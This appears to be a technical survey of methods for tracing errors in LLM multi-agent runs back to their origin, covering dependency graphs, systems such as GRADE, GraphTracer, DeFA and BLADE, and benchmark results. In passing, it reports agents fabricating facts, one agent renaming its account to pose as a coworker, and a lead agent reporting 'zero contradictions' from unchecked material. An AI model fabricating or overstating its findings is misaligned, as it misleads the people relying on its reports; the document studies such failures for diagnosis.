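Models can give different answers to the same input, so a single comparison is not enough. Let C be a claim in the later step, such as "12 million visitors", and let *s* be the suspected source. The investigator generates the step several times with *s* and several times without it, then estimates:

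effect of *s* = P(C given the full input) − P(C given the input without *s*)

An effect near 1 means that the claim depends on the source. An effect near 0 means that the model produces the claim about as often without the source, but the agent may still have used it in the original run. For example, the editor could have got the 12 million figure from either analysis. Removing only one has an effect near 0 because the other still supplies the figure. Removing both would probably make the figure disappear.

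The same ambiguity arose in a multiple-choice test by Sadhu and colleagues, in which models chose the correct holding, or legal conclusion, for an excerpt from a US court decision. The researchers changed only the name of a precedent in the excerpt, replacing it with "Doe v. Roe". This changed between 0% and 22% of answers, depending on the model. When the answer stayed the same, the test could not show whether the model had ignored the precedent or had got the same information from the rest of the excerpt.

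A change in output can be misleading too. When Sadhu and colleagues reworded the question about Article 8 without changing its meaning, the verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases. Removing a message also changes the length and layout of the input, so an investigator should compare the result with that of a harmless edit, such as replacing an irrelevant message of similar length.

With ten repetitions per edge, testing all 1,225 read edges would take 12,250 model calls, plus the unaltered runs for comparison. Testing only 97 candidate edges would take 970. Removal therefore works best for checking candidate edges already found with a method that takes less computation.

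### GRADE and the counterfeit graphs

A graph may combine edges from several of these methods, and some will be more reliable than others. *GRADE* (Zhao, 2026) proposes labelling each dependency edge with the evidence for it. An edge is *observed* if the log shows the access, for example when one step edits a file and a later step opens it. It is *declared* if developers have added logging to record accesses that the original log omitted; the term does not refer to an agent's own account of its sources. It is *inferred* if no access was recorded and the link is assumed under a stated rule. The crudest rule, full history, assumes that every step used every earlier one, which gives the 1,225 edges of the 50-step run.

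Zhao says that even an observed edge records "shared access to a resource, not proven reliance". The edges also depend on the rule for choosing the earlier step. In tau-bench, a set of database tasks, the log does not show which earlier reading of the database led to a change, so Zhao links the change to all earlier readings. For files and web pages, the edge goes back to the most recent access to the same item. In tau2-bench, another set of database tasks, it goes back to the most recent step that produced an identifier the later step uses.

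Zhao applied these rules to 3,114 runs from six collections: the two sets of database tasks, three sets of programming tasks and one of web browsing. The study tested whether the edges help to predict which runs failed. All the edges were of the observed grade, so it did not test whether mixing grades in one graph is useful.

A graph can seem to predict failure simply because longer runs have more edges and also fail more or less often. Zhao therefore started with a simple model that knew only the size of each run, measured by its numbers of steps, tool calls, decisions and agents. The next model also received four features of the dependency graph, each divided by the number of steps, *n*:

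- *density*: the number of edges;
- *depth*: the number of edges in the longest chain;
- *blast*: the largest number of later steps that depend directly on any one step;
- *audit*: the largest number of earlier steps that any one step depends on directly.

The museum run has six steps and six use edges, so its density is 1. Its longest chain has four edges, so its depth is 0.67. Two steps depend on the research agent's report, and the editor depends on two analyses, so blast and audit are both 0.33. Under full history, density would be (*n* − 1)/2 and the other three features would all be (*n* − 1)/*n*, so a model could learn only the length of the run from them.

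The recovered edges improved prediction on three of the six collections. The scores below (ROC-AUC) give the chance that the model ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Collection | Run size only | With recovered edges | With rewired edges | With a simple chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau-bench (database) | 0.619 | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.618 |
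| SWE-agent (programming) | 0.628 | 0.713 | 0.710 | 0.595 |
| SWE-Gym (programming) | 0.663 | 0.804 | 0.811 | 0.827 |
| OpenHands (programming) | 0.698 | 0.695 | 0.693 | 0.698 |
| tau2-bench (database) | 0.722 | 0.706 | 0.713 | 0.715 |
| AgentRewardBench (web) | 0.765 | 0.756 | 0.761 | 0.754 |

None of the three gains held up under every check. SWE-agent's 600 runs cover only 35 tasks, and its gain vanished when Zhao split the data so that no task appeared in both the training and test sets. SWE-Gym's gain vanished when the size-only model could also use 1/*n* and log *n*. The gain on tau-bench remained in both checks, but it was no longer clearly above zero when Zhao allowed for the choice of tasks.

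The last two columns of the table come from artificial graphs. For the rewired graph, Zhao kept the number of earlier steps that each step depended on but picked those steps at random. The simple chain links each step to the one before it, regardless of what the step read. Zhao registered two predictions before running the test. The first was that the recovered edges would beat the rewired ones, but the average difference was −0.0003, and no collection showed a reliable difference after correction for multiple tests. The second was that the recovered edges would beat the chain by more than 0.02 on most collections, but they did so on only two of six.

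Edges to randomly chosen steps improved prediction about as much, so the gains are not evidence that the recovered edges point to the right steps. The recovered edges may still be correct, or useful for finding an error's origin. Half of the features, density and audit, cannot change under this kind of rewiring, so they could not distinguish the real graph from the rewired one.

The museum run shows how different the two tasks are. Suppose someone rewires two of its edges, so that step 3 draws on step 1 instead of step 2, and step 4 draws on step 3 instead of step 2. Every step still has the same number of sources and all four features keep the same values, so Zhao's model would make the same prediction. But a backward trace from the final answer now reaches steps 5, 4, 3 and 1, and no longer reaches step 2, where the error began with a misreading.

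The recovered edges had no consistent advantage on unfamiliar collections either. When Zhao trained the model on five collections and tested it on the sixth, the recovered edges had their largest lead over the rewired edges on SWE-Gym, scoring 0.590 against 0.481. When the training data contained no programming tasks, both scores fell below chance and the rewired edges scored higher, at 0.379 against 0.343.

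In the memory-search experiment, by contrast, rewiring eliminated the graph's entire gain of 4.55 percentage points. Wang and colleagues changed which records the edges joined but kept each record's number of edges of each type. Their system had to find particular records, whereas Zhao's model needed only a few summary figures for the whole run. Tracing an error to its origin also requires finding a particular record, so the memory result is more relevant here, though it doesn't show how often a backward trace would reach the origin.

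Measuring that would require runs with human labels for both the use edges and the step where the error began. Zhao notes that no collection of agent runs has reliable dependence labels on a large scale. The Who&When runs have labelled errors, but the 126 failed runs that Zhao examined had only the dependency edges assumed under full history.

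## Tracing backward from a failure

The investigator narrows a backward trace to a few suspect steps by picking one wrong claim in the output and checking what each step in the trace did to it.

```
trace_back(symptom, failed_claim, graph):
    ancestors = {symptom}
    repeat until no new steps appear:
        add every step with an edge into a step in ancestors
    relevant = the steps in ancestors that bear on failed_claim
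    for each step in relevant, earliest first:
        compare the step with its sources
        label it: correct, origin, carrier, amplifier or repair
    return the origins and amplifiers, most likely cause first
```

In the museum run, the symptom is step 6 and the failed claim is "12 million visitors". The first pass adds step 5, the second adds steps 3 and 4, the third adds step 2 and the fourth adds step 1. All five steps bear on the visitor figure. If the editor had also used a message about opening hours, the trace would have collected that message too, and the relevance test would have discarded it.

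The investigator labels steps in chronological order because they have to know whether a step's sources contained an error to tell whether the step inherited it. Step 1 has no source in the run, so the investigator has to check it against the database, and finds it correct. Comparing each later step with its sources then gives the labels in the original table. The ranking puts the origin (step 2) ahead of the amplifier (step 5).

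Tracing a different failed claim can lead to a different origin. If the investigator had started from "confirmed by two analyses", the origin would be step 5, because no earlier step mentions confirmation. An answer with several faults may therefore need several traces.

### How far back the origin lies

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs, 88 of them from Who&When. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the failure and the later points at which agents reused the wrong information. The number of such hops between origin and symptom ranged from two to eight, with a median of five.

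Edges alone may rule out very few steps at that distance. In the earlier 50-step example, where each step used at most two others, a trace of five links could reach 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 steps, more than the whole run. Most of the narrowing therefore has to come from the relevance test and the ranking.

On Who&When, the symptom appeared a median of 5.5 steps after the origin. The median was 18 steps in the hand-built system, Magentic-One, and 5 in the automatically assembled ones. It was also higher for misread or dropped observations, like the one in the museum run (8.5 steps), than for wrong decisions (6) or fabrications (5). Wang and colleagues suggest that agents usually accept and report a fabricated fact within a few turns but carry a misread one further. However, there were only 10 misreadings, and by their percentages about 23 of the 25 fabrications came from the automatically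 assembled systems, whose runs were short, so the difference may only reflect the length of the runs.

A language model made these annotations from a written protocol, and the researchers have not yet measured its agreement with human annotators. The origin it marked matched the human-labelled decisive step in 40 of the 88 Who&When runs, came earlier in 37 and came later in 11. When it came earlier, a plan or list of facts had usually contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it at the labelled step. In those cases, a trace that correctly reached the plan or list would count as a mistake on the benchmark.

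### Following citations

GraphTracer gives each output an identifier and prompts agents to cite the earlier outputs they are using. It draws an edge for each citation and creates nodes only for outputs that a later step cites. Zhang and colleagues report about half as many nodes as steps and 2.5 edges per node, so a 50-step run would have about 25 nodes and 62 edges. A graph this small is quick to search, but it may leave out messages that agents used without citing.

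To find candidates, GraphTracer collects all the ancestors of the wrong information in the final output and ranks them by impact:

impact = α × (number of steps that cite the node) + (1 − α) × (number of paths from sources to the failure that pass through it)

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. In the museum run, two paths lead from the table to the final answer, one through each analyst. Using simple counts, step 2 scores 2 because it lies on both paths and two steps cite it. Step 5 also lies on both paths, but only one step cites it, so it scores 2 − α. Each analyst scores 1. Step 2 correctly ranks first, but only because an error there would spread widely. It would still have ranked first if the table itself had been wrong.

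GraphTracer therefore needs a second check, in which another model simulates correcting each candidate. Zhang and colleagues used the confirmed cases to train an 8-billion-parameter model. Given a failed run and its graph, this model predicts the root cause and the path to the failure.

Natural failures were scarce, so they also created failures by damaging successful runs. They corrupted a source that many steps cited, made two sources of the same conclusion contradict each other, or removed an important edge. They then reran the affected part and kept the run if it failed and its graph hadn't changed too much. The natural and created failures together made up 2,147 annotated cases.

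Their formula for choosing where to inject a fault gives more weight to nodes with more citations, but no weight to any node that draws on a source. In the museum run, it could select only step 1, not step 2, where an agent misread a correct source. The other training cases can include such misreadings, but a model trained on many corrupted sources may learn to attribute failures to sources too often.

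During training, half of the model's reward depended on naming the right root cause and half on the path. The path score was e<sup>−d</sup>, where *d* is the number of nodes that must be added to or removed from the model's path to match the labelled one. This score works poorly when an error branches. If the label for the museum run were 2–3–5–6 and the model answered 2–4–5–6, *d* would be 2 and the path score only 0.14, although the error took both routes. A single path also leaves out one of the two analyses that led the editor to write "confirmed".

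Zhang and colleagues tested GraphTracer on 127 of the 184 Who&When cases. When GraphTracer was not given the correct answer to the task, it found the labelled step in 28.0% of hand-built runs and 44.4% of automatically assembled ones. AgenTracer, a model that analyses the order of steps instead of their dependencies, scored 20.7% and 38.3%. On GraphTracer's own test set, where the labels include paths, its path accuracy without the answer ranged from 13% for programming to 41% for mathematics.

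### Ranking by position

Wang's AgentTrace finds a root cause in about 0.12 seconds without calling a language model. It follows links back from the error, up to ten deep, then scores each step on 17 features in five groups. The step's position gets 70% of the weight and its connections in the graph get 20%. The remaining 10% covers wording such as "error" or "maybe", changes of agent, the agent's role and any stated confidence.

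AgentTrace's graph shows the order of steps more than how data was used. In the test set, 61% of edges connect consecutive actions by the same agent, 27% connect the sending of a message to its receipt, and only 12% connect a step that produced data to a step that used it.

All 550 test scenarios are synthetic. Wang generated correct runs of 8 to 15 steps from templates, inserted one bug in each, and carried its effects into the later steps. Wang put 60% of the bugs at step 2 or 3 and only 10% at step 7 or later. AgentTrace ranked the bug first in 94.9% of scenarios, while GPT-4 identified it in 68.5%. In nearly half of its mistakes, GPT-4 chose the step where the failure became visible.

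Most of AgentTrace's score came from its position features. It found 87.3% of the bugs using those alone, 34.5% using only structural features, and 92.4% using both, so structure added only about 5 percentage points. AgentTrace also found 92.7% of the bugs at step 7 or later, so it was not simply picking early steps.

The published formula does not explain how position could work so well. It averages four values, each scaled from 0 to 1: how far the step is from the start of the log, how far it is from the end, its distance to the error in the graph, and its depth in the graph. The first two always add up to 1. If depth is measured from the start of the graph, the other two also add up to 1 in the museum run. Step 2, for example, is three links from the symptom (0.75) and one from the start (0.25). Every step, including the origin and the symptom, therefore gets a position score of 0.5, and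 the same would happen in any simple chain. The program may calculate these values differently from the printed formula.

Wang argues that position matters beyond the benchmark because early planning and routing decisions affect everything that follows. The trajectory study partly supports this, as half of its Who&When failures originated in roughly the first 18% of the run. But in a 100-step run, that still leaves about 18 candidate steps, and the other half of the failures originated later. AgentTrace has yet to be tested on real failures, which may have several causes.

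### Labelling errors forward

*Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) follows the basic algorithm more closely. Its system, EMFA, first uses the user's question to determine what a successful answer must contain. It then searches the last five steps for the latest one that directly answers the question and treats that step as the symptom. If the run never produced an answer, the symptom is the last step.

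EMFA uses a language model to divide the run into subtasks and draw an edge between two steps, or two subtasks, when one used information from the other. If an agent replies immediately after receiving an instruction, a simple rule adds an edge between the instruction and the reply in case the model missed it. EMFA then traces back from the symptom and keeps only the steps and subtasks that directly or indirectly supplied information to it.

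The model next goes through these steps in time order and records whether each one introduced, propagated, transformed or corrected a deviation. This matters because the earliest mistake in a run may have done no harm. If the research agent had queried the wrong year and then fixed its query, the wrong query would be the earliest mistake but couldn't explain the 12 million in the final answer.

EMFA's labels do not identify amplifiers directly, because a step that transforms an error may be a carrier, and one that repeats it word for word may be an amplifier. In the museum run, the first analyst transformed the error into a daily figure without making it worse, while the editor amplified it without changing the number.

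The model selects up to two candidates from these labels, preferring the earliest uncorrected deviation that affected later work. EMFA adds up to two more from a separate search for loops. The model then judges from the log, without a rerun, which correction would have made the run succeed.

Using GPT-4o, and without being given the correct answers, EMFA found the labelled step in 32.8% of hand-built runs and 50.0% of automatically assembled ones. When the model picked candidates directly from the log and the final check stayed the same, accuracy was 19.0% and 29.4%, so the labels and loop search seem to help considerably. But EMFA's lead of 3.45 percentage points over the next-best method on the hand-built runs is only two runs out of 58. Three newer models did worse than GPT-4o, scoring 25% to 29% on the hand-built runs and about 40% on the others, possibly because EMFA's instructions suit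 GPT-4o particularly well.

### Starting from suspicious steps

A trace that starts from the symptom can miss the origin if the graph is missing even one edge. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng et al., 2026) instead looks for suspicious steps throughout the run and traces from each in both directions.

DeFA first builds an event dependency graph that includes every step. A language model reads the log's format and writes rules for pairing related events, such as a tool request with its result or an assignment with the work that followed. An ordinary program applies these rules. The model then adds edges where a step used earlier content, noting what the source supplied and what the later step did with it. For long runs, the model reads one segment at a time in full, along with summaries of the others.

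The model then checks every step against the requirements of the task and lists the steps that may have contributed to the failure. For each listed step, it traces where the problem came from and whether later steps continued, amplified or corrected it. These traces form a second graph, the failure propagation graph, which can also include steps that did not look suspicious at first. Finally, the model compares the steps in this graph and chooses the decisive error.

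Deng and colleagues illustrate this with a Who&When run in which the system had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with *Demon Slayer* in tenth place and *Wonder Woman 1984* just below it. At step 16, another agent wrongly put *Wonder Woman 1984* in the top ten and left out *Demon Slayer*. The answer at step 19 was five films instead of six. The path was 12 → 16 → 19, and DeFA correctly attributed the failure to step 16. As in the museum run, the earliest step on the path contained a correct table.

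With the model GLM-5.2, DeFA found the labelled step in 52.7% of the 184 Who&When runs and in 80.3% of 300 text runs from Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark with deliberately injected errors. The Pro runs seem much easier, since GLM-5.2 scored 69.7% on them just by reading the whole log at once, compared with 17.9% on Who&When.

Deng and colleagues also removed parts of the system and repeated the Who&When test.

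| Version of DeFA | Labelled step among the final candidates | Correct step chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 83.2% | 52.7% |
| Without the event dependency graph | 77.7% | 42.4% |
| Without the failure propagation graph | 78.8% | 40.8% |
| Without either graph | 73.4% | 36.4% |
| Same candidates, but without propagation edges in the final choice | 83.2% | 40.2% |

The last row is the clearest evidence that the paths help. When the model was given the same steps and their contents but not the connections between them, it scored 12.5 percentage points lower. But removing the connections also removed the written explanations of how one step affected another, so those explanations may account for some of the gain. None of the versions tested this with randomly rewired edges, which Zhao's study of failure prediction used.

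Even the full system omitted the labelled step from the final candidates in about 17% of runs. When the step was included, the model chose it about 63% of the time. In runs of 33 to 130 steps, overall accuracy was 17.2%.

### Strict edges and simple rules

Three other systems search dependency graphs. *FALAT* (Rafi, Ahasanuzzaman and colleagues, 2026) compares the run with an expected solution. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter test for edges. CHIEF, which Yawen Wang and colleagues introduced in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), organises the run into a hierarchy. The table gives each system's accuracy on Who&When, using Liao and colleagues' figures for CHIEF.

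| System | Graph and search | How it chooses a step | Automatically assembled runs | Hand-built runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT | Finds regions that depart from the expected solution, then traces dependencies among decisions, tool outputs and messages | Judges whether correcting the step would recover the expected result | 46.0% | 29.1% |
| DCFA | Makes a first guess, then searches the graph forward and backward from it | Compares how much simulated corrections would improve the answer | 44.8% | 20.7% |
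| CHIEF | Builds a hierarchical causal graph | Ranks candidate errors within the graph | 45.6% | 29.3% |

The scores are not directly comparable. FALAT's scores come from its best configurations, and Liao and colleagues list only 38.0% for it on the automatically assembled runs. DCFA's scores are averages over six models that had the correct answer to the task. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested CHIEF with two other models, and it scored lower on both sets of runs.

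DCFA accepts an edge only if the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. If the model applied this rule strictly, the museum trace would stop at the editor and never reach the research agent. Neither analysis was necessary for the figure of 12 million, and neither was sufficient for "confirmed by two analyses", so the model would reject the edges from steps 3 and 4 to step 5. A rule meant to remove false edges can therefore remove the route to the origin whenever an agent combines several sources.

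CoLFA, a system by Luo and colleagues, starts from the final result and uses fixed rules to select steps. It links two steps if one is an assignment and the other is the work that followed, if they are adjacent and by different agents, or if they share a distinctive number, identifier or quotation. A language model then reads the selected steps in detail, along with a short overview of the whole run.

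In the multi-agent runs of LongRCA, a benchmark averaging 156 steps per run, steps selected this way included the labelled error 26.7 percentage points more often than the same number of most recent steps. On Who&When, providing every step in detail lowered one model's accuracy from 44.6% to 39.1% and another's from 46.7% to 42.4%. Discarding irrelevant steps can therefore improve accuracy as well as save work.

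The rules exclude any text that appears in more than about a quarter of the records, because it doesn't point to a particular source. In the museum run, they would exclude "12 million" for this reason. CoLFA could still follow the handoffs, but the more widely an error spreads, the less the wrong figure helps in finding its source.

### What no path carries

A dependency graph can show that the editor used both analyses, but not that the editor should have checked the original table. The missing check is also hard to infer from the absence of an edge. The six steps in the museum run form 15 pairs, nine of which have no use edge, and most of those missing edges are harmless. To see that the missing edge from the table to the editor mattered, an investigator has to know that someone was supposed to check the figure.

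Such omissions are common. In the trajectory study, the model found missing or incomplete verification in 44 of the 95 failed runs, though most runs had other problems as well. FALAT's expected solution can help reveal a missing step. EMFA includes simple checks for required actions, and DeFA's search for suspicious steps can flag an omitted operation. All three methods depend on a correct idea of what should have happened.

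Information that an agent never sent leaves a similar gap. In ten of the automatically assembled runs, the manager gave its team a garbled or different task, so the agents who answered never received the user's real question. Their work could follow correctly from the task they were given. An investigator would find the mistake only by comparing the manager's message with the user's request, so the graph has to include that request.

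Wang and colleagues also describe an agent that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A backward trace from the last waiting message could lead to the agent's belief that it had asked Alex, but not to the missing reply, because no such step exists. The investigator would have to compare the actual recipient with the one named in the task.

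Agents can also fail by repeating steps without making progress. Repeated steps appeared in 33 of the 95 runs. Each round may contain accurate information and draw correctly on the round before, so no false claim passes along the edges. EMFA therefore builds a separate loop graph, using a language model to compare the goals, actions, results and progress of successive rounds. This graph connects steps that keep addressing the same unsolved problem, even if they belong to different subtasks and no information path joins them.

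For each loop, EMFA looks for the earliest step that started or sustained the repetition. It also checks whether an agent received a poor instruction, failed to follow a good one or kept trying an approach that had already failed. Without the loop search, accuracy fell from 50.0% to 33.3% on the automatically assembled runs, but only from 32.8% to 31.0% on the hand-built ones. The full system could examine four candidates and the version without the loop search only two, so some of the difference may come from having more chances to include the right step.

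Some final answers don't come from an agent. Wang and colleagues searched the text of Who&When and found that a content filter had crashed the orchestrator in 26 of the 58 hand-built runs. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The benchmark attributes the failure to an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. Unless the log records the crash and the software's answer as steps, a backward trace has no correct place to start.

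## Telling an agent that introduced an error from one that passed it on

An edge in a dependency graph shows that information travelled from one step to another, but not whether the receiver used it correctly. In BLADE's presidential birthplaces case, an investigator can locate the error only by comparing the code's output (Braintree and Honolulu) with the next agent's report (Honolulu and Quincy).

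*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) separates two kinds of error in a single model's step-by-step solution to a mathematics problem. *Native errors* are made in the step itself, while *accumulation errors* occur when a valid step relies on a wrong earlier one. Mehrotra and colleagues make much the same distinction between computation and cascade errors.

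Whether a step follows from earlier ones is usually clear in mathematics, but more open to dispute in messages between agents. The editor's "confirmed by two analyses" was reasonable if the editor could assume that the analysts had used separate sources, but a mistake if the editor was responsible for checking. To settle such cases, an investigator needs a rule that defines the sender's and receiver's responsibilities to each other.

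### Blame at a boundary

Programmers have a rule for assigning blame when functions, the reusable parts of a program, go wrong. A software contract sets conditions on a function's input (pre-conditions) and its output (post-conditions). Greenberg (2016), in *Space-Efficient Latent Contracts*, summarises how blame works in simple cases. The caller is to blame if a pre-condition fails, and the function that was called is to blame if a post-condition fails. For example, a function that calculates visitors per day might require the number of days to be above zero. If the caller passes zero days, the caller is at fault. If the input is valid but the function returns a negative average, the function is at fault.

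The same rule can apply to messages, with the sender as the caller and the receiver as the function. The first analyst calculated correctly from a wrong figure, so the blame moves back to the research agent. The research agent had received a correct table but wrote a wrong figure, so it introduced the error.

However, agents seldom have written contracts. *Maat* (2026) argues for checking explicit contracts wherever work passes between agents, and points out that a message can have the right format and still break a rule about prices, payouts or tax. In the museum run, "12 million" is a well-formed visitor count, so only a rule requiring it to match the table would have stopped it.

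A broken contract is also only a clue to where the fault lies. *Does Blame Shifting Work?*, by Lazarek, King and colleagues, noted that researchers valued blame because it was supposed to narrow the search for a bug, but that no empirical or theoretical evidence at the time connected blame with the location of bugs.

### How BLADE audits a handoff

Guo and colleagues treat every handoff as having an unwritten contract. The receiver should preserve the source's meaning, avoid treating uncertain information as fact and respect the task's requirements. BLADE checks handoffs against this contract in three stages, using a model called Jev that chooses among fixed options and gives each a probability.

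In the first stage, Jev answers four questions about every step after the first: which earlier step it mainly depends on, which it repeats, which it contradicts and which it repairs. "None" is always an option. BLADE keeps a link if its probability is at least 0.3. For each question, the probabilities add up to 1, so at most three earlier steps can reach the threshold. If an agent relied equally on four sources and Jev gave each a probability of 0.25, BLADE would keep none of those links.

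In the second stage, BLADE audits how each step used its sources, checking at most the two with the highest "depends on" probabilities. In a 50-step run, it audits at most 97 of the 1,225 possible pairs. Jev receives the whole log and the user's request, which BLADE has split into separate requirements, and assigns each handoff one of nine labels.

| Group | Label | What the receiver did with the source |
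|---|---|---|
| Kept | Faithful use | Used it accurately and within the task's requirements |
| Kept | Unrelated | Did not use it |
| Kept | Unknown | The log does not show how the receiver used it |
| Breach | Unverified adoption | Treated an assumption, estimate or unverified claim as fact |
| Breach | Inapplicable use | Relied on information about the wrong thing, period or unit, or treated incomplete results as complete |
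| Breach | Misinterpretation | Misread, distorted or misapplied it |
| Breach | Correction with new error | Fixed one problem and introduced another |
| Inherited or repaired | Propagation | Carried an existing problem forward without adding one |
| Inherited or repaired | Correction | Fixed a problem without adding one |

Jev also classifies each step as an agent's decision or as evidence, such as a tool's output. BLADE discards the "kept" labels and all labels on evidence steps. It combines the remaining labels with the links and the task's requirements in what Guo and colleagues call a blame graph.

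In the third stage, Jev reads the full log again, this time with the blame graph, and names the step where the first decisive error occurred. Its instructions describe the links and labels as hints that may be wrong. Jev can choose any step, even one in which no audit found a problem. Deng and colleagues' DeFA, by contrast, lets the final judge choose only from the steps in the failure propagation graph.

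To label the museum run correctly, Jev would have to mark the handoff from the table to the research agent as a misinterpretation and the handoffs to the two analysts as propagation. The editor is harder to label because BLADE has no category for amplifying an error. "Unverified adoption" fits because the editor presented an unchecked figure as confirmed, but "propagation" also fits because the figure itself did not change. If Jev chose unverified adoption, steps 2 and 5 would both have breaches, and the final stage should pick step 2 because it is meant to identify the first decisive error.

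The audits can miss some errors. If an agent makes up a figure without drawing on any earlier step, there may be no handoff to examine. If the museum table had listed 12 million, the research agent would have used that figure faithfully, and the table could not be labeled because it is only evidence. In both cases, Jev would have to find the error in the final stage without help from the audits.

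### What the audits add

To measure the value of the audits, Guo and colleagues varied the evidence that Jev received while keeping the final question and the candidate steps the same. The two Who&When subsets contain natural failures. The other two subsets come from Who&When Pro, which has injected errors, and use Magentic-One and DyLAN, a system in which agents debate. The table gives the share of runs in which Jev found the labelled step, with the number of runs, calculated from the published percentages, in brackets.

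| Subset | Runs | No graph | Dependencies only | Dependencies and audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-Crafted (natural) | 58 | 24.1% (14) | 27.6% (16) | 31.0% (18) |
| Algorithm-Generated (natural) | 126 | 50.0% (63) | 51.6% (65) | 54.0% (68) |
| Magentic-One (injected) | 811 | 78.7% (638) | 78.4% (636) | 80.9% (656) |
| DyLAN (injected) | 152 | 52.6% (80) | 53.9% (82) | 56.6% (86) |

Dependencies alone made almost no difference. They added two correct answers on three of the subsets and lost two on Magentic-One. Adding the audits corrected 34 answers and made 5 correct ones wrong. The net gain of 29 is unlikely to be due to chance, but 20 of the 29 came from Magentic-One. On the natural failures, the audits gained only five correct answers in 184 runs, too few to establish that they help there.

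Guo and colleagues also shuffled the evidence, moving links and labels to random pairs of steps. On Magentic-One, this lowered accuracy to 76.7%, below the score with no graph, so the labels helped only when attached to the right handoffs. On the natural failures, Jev did slightly better with shuffled evidence than with none, by one run on Hand-Crafted and three on Algorithm-Generated. The unshuffled evidence was still better, but again by only five runs in total.

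Most of the benefit came from the breach labels. Removing them on Magentic-One lost 22 correct answers and gained one. When Guo and colleagues kept the breach labels and removed the other findings, accuracy stayed at 80.9%, so marking carriers and repairs did not improve the result. The carrier and repair labels might still help a person follow an error through a run. But the benchmark does not label carriers, so nobody can tell from these tests how often the "propagation" label was right.

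Auditing more handoffs did not necessarily help. On three subsets, BLADE matched or beat a version that audited every pair, while examining 13% to 23% as many pairs. The choice of sources did matter. On DyLAN, auditing the most recent steps instead of the likely sources reduced the share of findings on the decisive step from 28.4% to 15.0% and lowered accuracy by two percentage points, or three runs.

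Jev makes the judgements in all three stages from the same log, so the blame graph adds no evidence from outside it. The improvement comes from asking Jev narrower questions first. If Jev misreads a table during an audit, it may well misread it again in the final stage. Guo and colleagues have not tested BLADE with a different model.

### Injected and natural errors

On Magentic-One, Jev labelled 70% of audited handoffs into the decisive step as breaches, compared with 4% of those into earlier steps. On DyLAN, the breach share rose from at most 6% in the decisions just before the decisive step to 42% at that step. Breach labels were much less informative on Who&When's natural failures.

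| | Decisions with a breach that were the decisive step | Decisions without a finding that were the decisive step |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One (injected) | 59.5% | 9.8% |
| Who&When (natural) | 11.9% | 5.2% |

In natural failures, a breach roughly doubled the chance that a decision was the decisive one, but about seven out of eight decisions with a breach were not decisive. An investigator who stopped at the first breach would usually blame the wrong step.

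Part of the difference probably comes from how the injected failures were made. *Who&When Pro* describes replaying the beginning of a successful run exactly, then inserting an error. According to *ReCast*, the benchmark keeps the result only if the change turns success into failure. The steps before the error therefore come from a run that succeeded, and most have little wrong with them. In a natural failure, earlier agents may have made real mistakes that were harmless or were later fixed. A correct audit would label those as breaches too, so many of the breach labels on other steps may be accurate.

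Natural failures also include many fabrications, which outnumbered misreadings in the runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues annotated. A handoff audit is poorly suited to finding fabrications, because they often have no source that Jev can compare with the agent's message.

Injecting an error can also leave marks that a natural error would not. In Who&When Pro's Magentic-One runs, a progress ledger records each instruction from the orchestrator. In 636 of the 811 runs, the injected step was the only event that did not match its ledger entry, so a method could have found it without understanding the task. Guo and colleagues removed the ledger before testing any method.

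### Faithful copying and failure to check

A receiver can pass on a message accurately and still be at fault for accepting it unchecked. Suppose the research agent had written "roughly 12 million, not yet checked" and an analyst had dropped the qualification. That would clearly be unverified adoption, because the analyst would have presented an uncertain figure as fact. In the museum run, the research agent stated the figure without qualification, so the analysts had no hint of a problem. A strict auditor could still label their steps as breaches, because the claim was unverified.

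Under that strict reading, nearly every carrier would be in breach, because agents seem to check each other rarely. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations and each held private information. It found no case in which an agent went back to a source to test another agent's factual claim, although agents did sometimes repeat a calculation. In one run, a lead agent made much the same mistake as the museum editor when it reported "Four distinct outlets, zero contradictions" after relying entirely on website text that another agent had quoted.

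The tagging was partly automated, so it may have missed some checks. The agents also worked across organisational boundaries, and a team with a single employer might behave differently. Still, if almost no receiver checks anything, labelling every failure to check as a breach would not help an investigator find where the error began.

It is more useful to record separately whether the receiving agent changed the information and whether it should have questioned what it received. The second depends on the agent's instructions, its tools and any warning signs in its input. If the museum software gave the editor only the two analyses, nothing in the editor's input contradicted 12 million, but if the software also included the original table, the editor had the correct figure and overlooked it. The use edges are the same in both cases, so an investigator needs the editor's saved input to judge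 how serious the failure was.

An agent that notices a contradiction and does nothing about it is even more responsible for passing on the error. In one run described by Shekkizhar and colleagues, a shopping agent noticed that a merchant's claim to be out of stock conflicted with a warehouse record showing available units, but it gave up on the purchase anyway. The error originated in the merchant's false claim, but the shopping agent had enough information to stop it from causing harm.

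The two faults also call for different fixes. A misreading may require a clearer prompt or a more capable model. On missing checks, Shekkizhar and colleagues found that verification happened only where the system enforced it, for example with a program that compared results and rejected any that differed too much. A similar program could have compared the research agent's figure with the table before either analyst received it.

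### Ambiguous messages

Sometimes the receiver misreads a message that was easy to misread. Suppose the museum database had returned a table with "1,200" under the heading "Visitors" and the footnote "Figures in thousands". A research agent that reported 1,200 visitors would have misread a correct source, but the table's layout would have contributed to the mistake.

BLADE has no label for an unclear source, because its unwritten contract puts duties only on the receiver. If another agent had written the confusing message, BLADE could audit how that agent used its own sources. But if that agent had used them faithfully and explained them badly, BLADE would issue no finding against it.

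An investigator could test the wording by giving the saved input several times to the same model and to other models. If the models overlook the footnote in most runs, changing the table is likely to prevent more errors than changing the research agent. If they overlook it in only one run in twenty, the original agent probably made an unusual slip. The investigator can then put the unit in the heading and repeat the test to see whether the misreadings stop.

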